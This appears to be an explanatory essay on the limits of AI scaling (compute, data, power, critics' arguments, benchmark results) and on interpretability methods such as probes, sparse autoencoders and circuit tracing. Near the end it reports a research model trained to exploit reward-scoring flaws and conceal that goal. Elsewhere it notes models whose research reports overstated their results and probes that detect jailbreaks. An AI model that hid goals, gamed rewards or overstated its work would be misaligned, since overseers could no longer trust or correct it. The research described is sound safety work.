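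Ord thinks repeating such returns will take a lot of computation. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's published graphs for o1 to compare two ways of raising its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 percent to about 80. Longer reasoning took about 100 times the computation per answer, while reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times the training computation. Sparse feedback is a likely reason. In pre-training a model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get a single mark, right or wrong.

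A developer also pays for training only once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. It could easily afford a hundredfold increase in reasoning for one important proof, but not for a free chatbot. Reinforcement learning looked cheap at first partly because developers did little of it. If it makes up 1 percent of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9 percent. Once it makes up half, the same increase raises the total by 450 percent.

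Ord's ratio comes from one model and one examination, and outsiders can't check whether it still holds because developers don't publish how much they spend on reinforcement learning. But his argument does show that the first gains are a bad basis for extrapolation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist supports this point in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observing that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, but that neither company has sped up twice. One would expect this pattern if each got a single boost when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning.

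METR explains Anthropic's progress differently. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's finding that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, probably mainly because AI now does much of the research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck or of strongly diminishing returns, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks in the published version. Nostalgebraist's account is at best incomplete, because reinforcement learning alone can't explain Anthropic's falling pre-training loss, which is measured before that stage.

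It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Slowdown After 2028* discusses experiments that gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The model trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original model caught up when given enough attempts, and it needed fewer to catch up as the reinforcement learning continued. If this held generally, reinforcement learning could not improve on the best answer the original model would give in several hundred tries. However, the experiments used a few hundred steps of training, and by 2026 companies were training on thousands of kinds of task. The limit would in any case rise with each improvement in pre-training.

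### Text

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast how large a training run could be by 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible, and that electricity would be the tightest limit, followed by chips and then data. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations, so a company in its position would have to make its runs nearly seven times larger every year to reach that size by 2030. The forecast may still prove correct about what is possible, but it is no longer a good guide to what developers are doing.

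The supply of text is the limit people worry about most, though training runs at present sizes are still some way from reaching it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three. At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. A run of nearly 3 × 10²⁸ operations would need all 300 trillion, and the run in Epoch AI's forecast would need about 800 trillion.

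Several things bring that point closer. Much of the available text is too poor to use, and developers often train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Many recent models are also sparse, using only a fraction of their weights on each token. They need less computing power for the same result but, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, more data. Developers can push the point further away by repeating good text (Chinchilla went through Wikipedia more than three times), training on images and video, or having existing models write new material. Model-written material works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can throw out the wrong answers.

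### Chips, electricity and the neighbours

The physical limits are better applied to a company's total computing power than to a single training run. A one-gigawatt site uses about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If it ran Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip introduced in 2022, and each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling, the site could power about 700,000 of them. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, they would finish 10²⁶ operations in about four days, and newer chips would be faster. No single Claude model from 2026 needed anywhere near the electricity such a site supplies in a year, but experiments, reinforcement learning and serving hundreds of millions of users do need that much.

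Chip factories can expand, and Epoch AI forecasts that chip supply will allow training runs more than four times as large as electricity supply will. Power is harder to expand quickly because a data centre needs a site, a grid connection, and often new generators and transmission lines, each with its own queue and permits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it.

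Local opposition makes the wait longer. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise and the water used for cooling. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American developments that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. A company that loses one site can usually look for another, so opposition delays construction more than it limits it. But if enough districts refuse, the remaining sites will have poor connections to the grid, and the delays will compound.

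### Money

At a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would pay for more than 500 such runs. At the same rental price, the run in Epoch AI's forecast would cost about $280 billion, which no company could raise for one model without strong evidence that the model would be profitable. Chips will get cheaper, but probably not fast enough to make a run of that size a routine purchase by 2030.

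In its lead-time analysis, Epoch AI expects investors to proceed in stages for this reason, paying for one expansion and seeing what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Money and construction time therefore limit growth together, because the longer a data centre takes to build, the earlier investors have to commit and the less they know about demand when they do.

Electricity is therefore likely to be the first limit, because a large site takes years to approve, build and connect. If AI companies' revenues disappointed, money would become the first limit instead, because investors could stop the next stage long before the grid did. The supply of text is likely to become a limit later, unless developers return to making each training run many times larger than the last. None of these limits applies directly to better algorithms, which on Anthropic's figures now improve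 its models more than larger runs do. The limits still slow the search for such algorithms, because the experiments run on the same chips.

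## Does scaling stop short of general intelligence?

Limits on electricity, money and text affect how fast scaling can continue, but some critics think no amount of these inputs would be enough to reach general intelligence. Gary Marcus and Ilya Sutskever think neural networks cope badly with cases unlike the ones they trained on. Yann LeCun thinks predicting text piece by piece is a poor basis for planning, and Rich Sutton thinks a system built to imitate people cannot find out for itself what works. François Chollet, who created a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, argues that being skilled at many tasks is different from being able to learn new ones quickly. They made most of these arguments before 2026, when AI systems did several things that the arguments gave reason not to expect.

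### Unfamiliar cases

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argues that a neural network fills in the gaps between examples it has seen, so it does well on similar cases and badly on "outliers". One of his examples is a Tesla that met a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. The car recognised neither the person, whom the sign partly hid, nor the sign, which was not in its usual place, and the driver had to take over.

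Ordinary software avoids this problem by using variables. A variable is a named slot for a value, and a rule such as x = y + 2 works for any value of y, including one nobody has tried before. Marcus's most recent evidence that AI needs such rules came from a 2021 competition to play NetHack, an old computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. A program made entirely of symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry 3 to 1.

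Defenders of scaling can reply that a language model can write down rules in words, algebra or code as it works, and then apply them. By 2026 models were doing this in games they had never seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra expressed the mechanics of such games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. Marcus could fairly take this as proof that symbols are useful, but no programmer put those symbols in, which weakens the case for adding a separate symbolic system.

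Sutskever's criticism carries weight because he did so much to make scaling succeed, as an author of AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI. In November 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are more like the first. He suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing reinforcement-learning tasks with public tests in mind. That would help explain why a model can excel on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when the user complains.

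One answer is that people only seem to learn faster because they are born with much of what they need, thanks to evolution. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concludes that human brains probably have a better way of learning, which AI researchers could also find.

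In the meantime developers can keep widening the range of practice tasks until few important cases are unfamiliar. Sutskever gives no reason why this must fail, though it could be slow and expensive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shows some of the promise and limits of this approach. It scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of Chollet's tests, where the previous record was 7.8 percent, but Anthropic developed the model after the test's format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below the older Claude Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks that training on similar puzzles would produce this pattern, but the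 test can't show what data Anthropic used.

### Prediction and world models

LeCun's best-known argument is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, the chance is 37 percent for a 1,000-token answer and about 1 in 22,000 for a 10,000-token answer.

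The algebra in LeCun's formula is right, but models can recover from mistakes. Patel has pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will often write that its approach is mistaken and start again. An automatic checker helps even more. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 4 in 100 million. The formula is still a fair warning about long tasks in which nothing reveals a mistake until the end.

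He also doubts that text prediction can give a system the world model it needs for planning. Researchers have tested a narrower version of this claim by training small networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, then checking whether the networks had formed a model of whatever produced the sequence.

The best-known positive result comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Othello players place discs on a 64-square grid and capture lines of their opponent's discs. The network saw each game only as a list of moves, without the board or the rules. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal about 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network.

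The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when they applied the same method to an untrained network. When they altered the internal activity to "flip" a disc, Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board to choose moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a simpler probe also worked if it looked for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white.

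Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A model trained on the shortest routes almost always proposed a legal next turn. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, the map included nonexistent streets that crossed over others in impossible ways. When they forced a detour at about 1 percent of turns, the share of rides the model completed correctly fell from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds.

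A model trained on random wanderings through the same streets handled detours far better, which suggests that the training data made much of the difference. Random journeys and random Othello games include many unusual situations, so a network has to track its position to predict what can come next. A network trained only on shortest routes can predict them with a less accurate map. Vafa and another group of colleagues reported a related failure in 2025. Their transformer predicted the orbits of planets accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces involved, it produced different, wrong laws for different sets of solar systems instead of Newton's law of gravity.

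These experiments show that next-item prediction can produce a world model and that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee one. They used small, single-task networks, so they are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra is more relevant, because ARC Prize describes it as building compact "symbolic world models" of unfamiliar games and using them to plan. LeCun could reply that a turn-based game on a grid is much easier to model than a kitchen, and ARC Prize's results don't rule that out.

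### Imitation and experience

Sutton objects to what language models learn from. He told Patel that training them amounts to showing them a situation and what a person did in it. This teaches a model what people say, not what will happen. It also gives the model no goal, and without a goal nothing it says is right or wrong, so it has no way to test its knowledge. If a user replies in an unexpected way, the model's weights don't change.

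Patel replied that imitation provides a starting point, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. A network with random weights would almost never produce a valid proof, whereas one trained on a lot of mathematics sometimes will. Patel added that people learn this way too, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton answered that people and squirrels both learn by trial and error, and that such copying is a small addition to it. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. He also compared human text with fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation.

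Sutton's description fits pre-training but not post-training, which gives models goals such as producing a valid proof or a working program. He makes an exception for mathematics, where the consequences of an assumption can be computed. He says the physical world is harder because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

He also warns that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it, and notes that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by doing without human games. But AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games, had already beaten the best human players. Systems that learn from experience may well supersede language models, but language models could still reach advanced AI before then.

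### Learning a new game

Chollet's argument rests on his 2019 definition of intelligence, which *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and experience and how hard the new tasks are. A developer with enough practice data can train a system to do almost any single task well, so its performance on that task is little evidence of how it would handle one nobody prepared it for. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

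In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 to test this ability. It puts a system into simple turn-based games without instructions, where it must discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. The leading models all scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The scoring was severe. For each level, a system scored (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1, where a was the number of actions it took and h was the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. A system that needed 100 actions where that player needed 10 would score 1 percent on that level. Later levels counted for more because they required a deeper understanding of the game.

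| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Set-up adapted to the developer's models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The two columns differ mainly in what a model can remember. In September's standard set-up, it could keep only the notes it wrote, while the adapted set-up also preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rules out software designed around the test. He has good reason to rule it out, because researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar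 game with the help of a hand-built program, and zero on an unfamiliar one.

Under Chollet's rule, a perfect score with general-purpose settings is legitimate. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on it. With either set-up, the rise from under 1 percent took about eight months, which is hard to reconcile with a low ceiling on ability.

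GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. It took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. This is also a good answer to Sutton, because the model had to act, see what happened and revise its view. But the score counts only actions inside the game, not the model's internal computation or the trillions of words it was trained on beforehand, and Chollet's definition takes prior experience into account. ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score on a closed set of games doesn't prove that a system is AGI.

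### New ideas in mathematics

Some critics doubt that language models can produce new ideas. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher whose company builds neurosymbolic systems, told Transformer that an LLM is like a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and more weights but always has holes. He argues that once training ends, a model can only recombine what it has stored.

Mathematics is the best place to test this claim, because novelty there is fairly easy to recognise and a proof is either valid or not. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. The best score when Tier 4 came out in July 2025 was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But those problems have known answers, so solving them doesn't require an idea that nobody has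 had.

Open problems are a stronger test. In the same month, OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. Port writes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. A few mathematicians coordinated the work but did not contribute to the mathematics.

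The work on the Riemann hypothesis was more of a collaboration. Levent Alpöge adapted a 1969 argument that Sergei Stepanov used to settle a comparable question in an easier area of mathematics. The argument depends on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced the technique with a series of mathematical transformations, and Claude determined how many the proof needed. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

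Claude also proved Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation, and wrote a 70-page paper explaining the proof. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools Claude chose. Shashua runs an AI company and has an interest in such claims, but mathematicians can read the proof for themselves. Cao could still call it a recombination of existing tools, but most human mathematics would then be recombination too, so this would not be a limit specific to AI.

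But all these results are in mathematics, the one field for which Sutton makes an exception. They are weaker evidence about work such as running a company or designing a drug, where a mistake may not show up for years.

### How well have past predictions held up?

Marcus suggested in 2022 that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He cited research in which larger models did little better on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He and a colleague had also asked GPT-3 to continue a story about a thirsty person whose glass of cranberry juice had a teaspoon of grape juice in it. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. Marcus's forecast has held up poorly for reasoning. He was closer to the truth in doubting that better word prediction would be enough on its own, since the large gains in reasoning from 2024 onwards depended on reinforcement learning.

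Marcus repeated the charge in November 2025 in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, writing that none of the industry's ever larger models had solved the core problems of hallucination, generalisation, planning and reasoning. A year later, he has a reasonable case on hallucination and generalisation, but he was wrong about planning and reasoning, at least for problems with clear goals.

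Sutskever said at about the same time that making everything 100 times larger would change AI but not transform it, and that the field was therefore back in an "age of research". His claim about scale remains untested, because developers did not enlarge their training runs that much in 2026. His claim about research looks right, since better methods seem to account for much of the year's progress. Progress did not slow down, however, contrary to what some may have taken him to mean.

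In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to AGI. GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the method would, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

Enthusiasts have made mistakes too. Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years. Nautilus noted in 2022 that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Forecasters in mathematics made the opposite error. Some had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035, and in October 2026, weeks before the proof, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Hinton seems to have mistaken one skill for a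 whole job. Sceptics have usually erred by treating a model's current failures as permanent.

### What the best systems still do badly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be correct every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

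Such mistakes are probably less common in ordinary use than the exam suggests, because its questions were selected to make models fail. But even a small error rate matters in long tasks. If nothing catches its mistakes, a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time would complete 20 steps correctly only 54 percent of the time. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors therefore still applies wherever checking is difficult.

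Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) suggests that models are also poor at inventing training methods. Epoch AI asked two models to match a method that human researchers had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method.

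Epoch AI's result seems to conflict with METR's finding that AI now does much of Anthropic's research. Both can be true, because most research consists of writing code, running experiments and improving existing methods, and models can speed up all of that without coming up with the central idea. But if advanced AI requires a fundamentally new method, Epoch AI's result is a reason to doubt that models of that generation would have found it alone.

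Another weakness is that AI needs far more data than people do. According to Transformer, a learner driver in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Language models also need far more text than people do. A child who hears or reads 20,000 words a day would take in about 110 million by the age of 15, whereas a language model may train on 18 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the child also learns from sight and touch and has a brain shaped by evolution, and the model ends up knowing far more facts. Where data are plentiful, the inefficiency costs money but need not limit ability. It matters more for rare diseases, unusual accidents and new fields of science, where there may be only a few cases to learn from.

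Models also do not learn on the job the way people do. Patel says a new researcher probably becomes productive within about six months, after learning how the company works. A model with frozen weights can only keep notes or consult a record of earlier work. Developers could let the weights keep changing, but Sutton points out that training a network on something new often damages what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic interference.

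Better memory can make up for some of this. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving a model's reasoning between moves raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points without changing its weights. Nobody has yet shown that such methods can replace months of experience in a job. This gap is probably the most serious remaining obstacle to advanced AI, because so much expert work depends on knowledge that people learn on the job.

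### Scaling or new ideas?

The critics agree that language models need something more, but they disagree about what. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus writes that he and Sutton see the same problems, but that he would rely less on reinforcement learning and more on symbolic methods and built-in constraints. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that scaling has weaknesses, but it gives little support to any particular replacement.

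New ideas contributed to the successes of 2026. The ARC Prize competition for outside teams is a fairly clean example, since the winning programs have to run offline. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. A press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, credits the winning system to Yi-Chia Chen, working with a small non-profit group in Vienna. The system used openly available AI, so it also benefited from other people's spending on training. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch, with only 76 million weights (less than 1/2,000 as many as GPT-3), scored 35.69 percent on the public version of the leaderboard.

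Liao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that one large model is not enough and that developers should combine many specialised agents. A single model has to compromise between tasks that pull its weights in different directions. By their estimate, its error after N training examples is roughly N^(−1/D), where D measures how many ways the combined tasks vary. If K specialists divide the tasks, the error is roughly K × N^(−1/d), where d is the same measure for the most complicated single task. With a billion examples, ten specialists, D = 20 and d = 4, the large model's error would be about 0.35 and the specialists' about 0.06.

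This calculation assumes that the single model finds no structure in its tasks and that the system always picks the right specialist. Large networks do find structure, and many already route each token through only some of their weights, so the real advantage of specialists is probably smaller. OpenAI's 10,000 agents show that combining agents can work, but they also used an enormous amount of computing power.

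Ideas and computing power are hard to separate in practice. Sutskever gives the example of a "value function", which estimates during a task whether things are going well. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but a typical reasoning model has to finish its answer before training can reward or penalise it. A good value function would reduce the computing power that reinforcement learning needs. Sutskever thinks developers could get the same results without one, but more slowly, so here the idea substitutes for more computing power.

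Other ideas may have no substitute, and continual learning could be one of them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50 percent, according to Transformer. If such an idea is missing, scaling in its strict sense will stop short of advanced AI. The broader claim that training neural networks in roughly today's way is a dead end in ability has become much harder to defend after 2026. A missing idea would not prove this claim if it turned out to be a new way of training the same kind of network, as the earlier breakthroughs were.

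## Why are deep learning systems hard to understand?

The argument that deep learning is a dead end for control rests mainly on the premise that neural networks are opaque. Researchers don't know why the arithmetic in a network produces the behaviour they see, even though networks are much easier to study than brains. They can record the activity of every unit, switch units on or off, and test any input. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) points out that researchers also know exactly what arithmetic each unit performs.

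### What the weights leave out

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three ways to understand a system that processes information, which are to know what task it performs, what procedure it follows, or what its physical parts do. The procedure often matters most in practice. For example, someone who knows that a chess program looks only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four. If people wrote the program, they can find its search depth in the code. The developers of a neural network know its task and its parts, but nobody wrote its procedure, which training produced by adjusting the network's weights.

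This is one reason experts contradict each other about whether anyone understands AI. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some engineers take "nobody understands AI" to mean that nobody knows how to train it, and naturally object. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges accepts that a language model is just statistics about words, but compares this to knowing that rivers are just water, which explains almost nothing about any given river. When a model writes a poem, each word depends on every word of the request, the poem so far, a small random factor and up to billions of weights. No one can keep track of all that, so an explanation has to leave most of it out and still be right about the important parts.

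### More features than units

A layer's *activations* are the numbers its units output for a particular input. A *feature* is something about the input that the activations represent, such as the fact that a text is in French. Researchers first hoped to find one unit for each feature, but many units responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains that a network that has to represent more concepts than it has units spreads each concept across many of them.

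Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features: French, cookery and anger. Its two activations define a point on a plane, and the network can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. French is (1, 0), cookery is (−0.5, 0.87) and anger is (−0.5, −0.87). If an input has several features, the layer adds their directions together. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

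| Input | Activations | French | Cookery | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text in French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A recipe | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A French recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| An angry French recipe | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more will coincide in only about 3 inputs in 10,000.

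A network can represent more concepts than it has units, but this makes it harder to read. With two units and three concepts, for example, the first unit outputs 1 for French and −0.5 for either cookery or anger, and neither unit stands for cookery. Real layers have thousands of units, so they can represent a huge number of concepts as directions that interfere with each other only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's primer *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that tens of thousands of units can represent millions of concepts this way.

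### Probes

A probe is a detector for one feature that a researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects examples with and without the feature, runs them through the network and records the activations x. A simple training procedure then finds a direction w and a constant b such that w·x + b is positive when the feature is present and negative when it is absent. The researcher tests the probe on new examples, preferably ones unlike the training examples.

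Probes can work very well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests in the activations of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights. They trained the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test included unfamiliar "jailbreaks", which are wordings meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The probes were nearly perfect even on this test, and they take little compute to run.

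To train a probe, researchers first have to think of a feature and find labelled examples of it, which is difficult for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT.

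### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told what they are. It is a second, simpler network that takes in activations recorded on large amounts of ordinary text and rewrites them as a combination of a few entries from a long "dictionary" of directions. If z lists how strongly each entry is active and x̂ is the reconstruction, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

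The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For the two-unit layer, an ideal dictionary would have three entries and translate (1, 0) into "French, strength 1". A person or another language model labels each entry by looking at the passages that activate it most.

One way to test a feature's label is to hold the feature at a high value and see how the model behaves. Gyges recounts that Anthropic found a feature in Claude that was active in discussions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic turned the feature up, Claude talked about the bridge whether or not it made sense. This is good evidence that one label is right, but not that the rest of the dictionary is right or complete.

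Smith and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. A detector based on a single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. A detector based on about 20 entries fit them, but did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on the unfamiliar test. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even an ordinary probe did worse when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the reconstruction had apparently lost relevant information. The team made this line of research a lower priority, though it had found the dictionaries useful for spotting quirks in its data, such as a difference in how often prompts ended in brackets.

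Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that this was the wrong test. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, so the result didn't show that the dictionaries were bad. That is a fair point, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested the dictionaries more directly, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations quite well using mostly the wrong features. Real activations may be easier to divide up than the artificial ones, but nobody knows their true features, so the same check can't be run on them.

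### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how a network gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. Each trace covers one prompt and one output token.

Ameisen and colleagues train a "replacement model", which swaps many of the original's units for features that are easier to interpret. On a small test network, their largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original for half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add corrections for the replacement's errors. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying the first feature's activity by the strength of the connection. This gives a graph of influences from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important parts.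 It typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. A person then labels the remaining features and groups related ones together.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement model with 30 million features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model sometimes chose a rhyme before it began a line of verse. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", it wrote a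 line ending in "habit" instead.

These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method doesn't explain attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words to draw on. And because the graph describes the replacement model, it may show a route to the answer that the original model doesn't take.

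The work was also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Each graph explains one output token, so at three hours per graph, a complete account of a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. An analyst could skip the dull tokens, and AI can now do some of the labelling, but a model working as an agent may write far more than 1,000 tokens in a day.

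The result most relevant to control came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the automatic scoring used in reinforcement learning, and to keep this goal hidden. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 prompts formatted as conversations, but in only one of the same prompts without that formatting. One supposed flaw was that the scoring gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the chance that the model would start such a verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent.

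So the tools can find a goal that a model's answers don't reveal. But the researchers knew this goal existed and had trained the replacement on text that described it. Marks, who helped create the model, later noted that searching its training data by meaning was a good alternative.

### Steering

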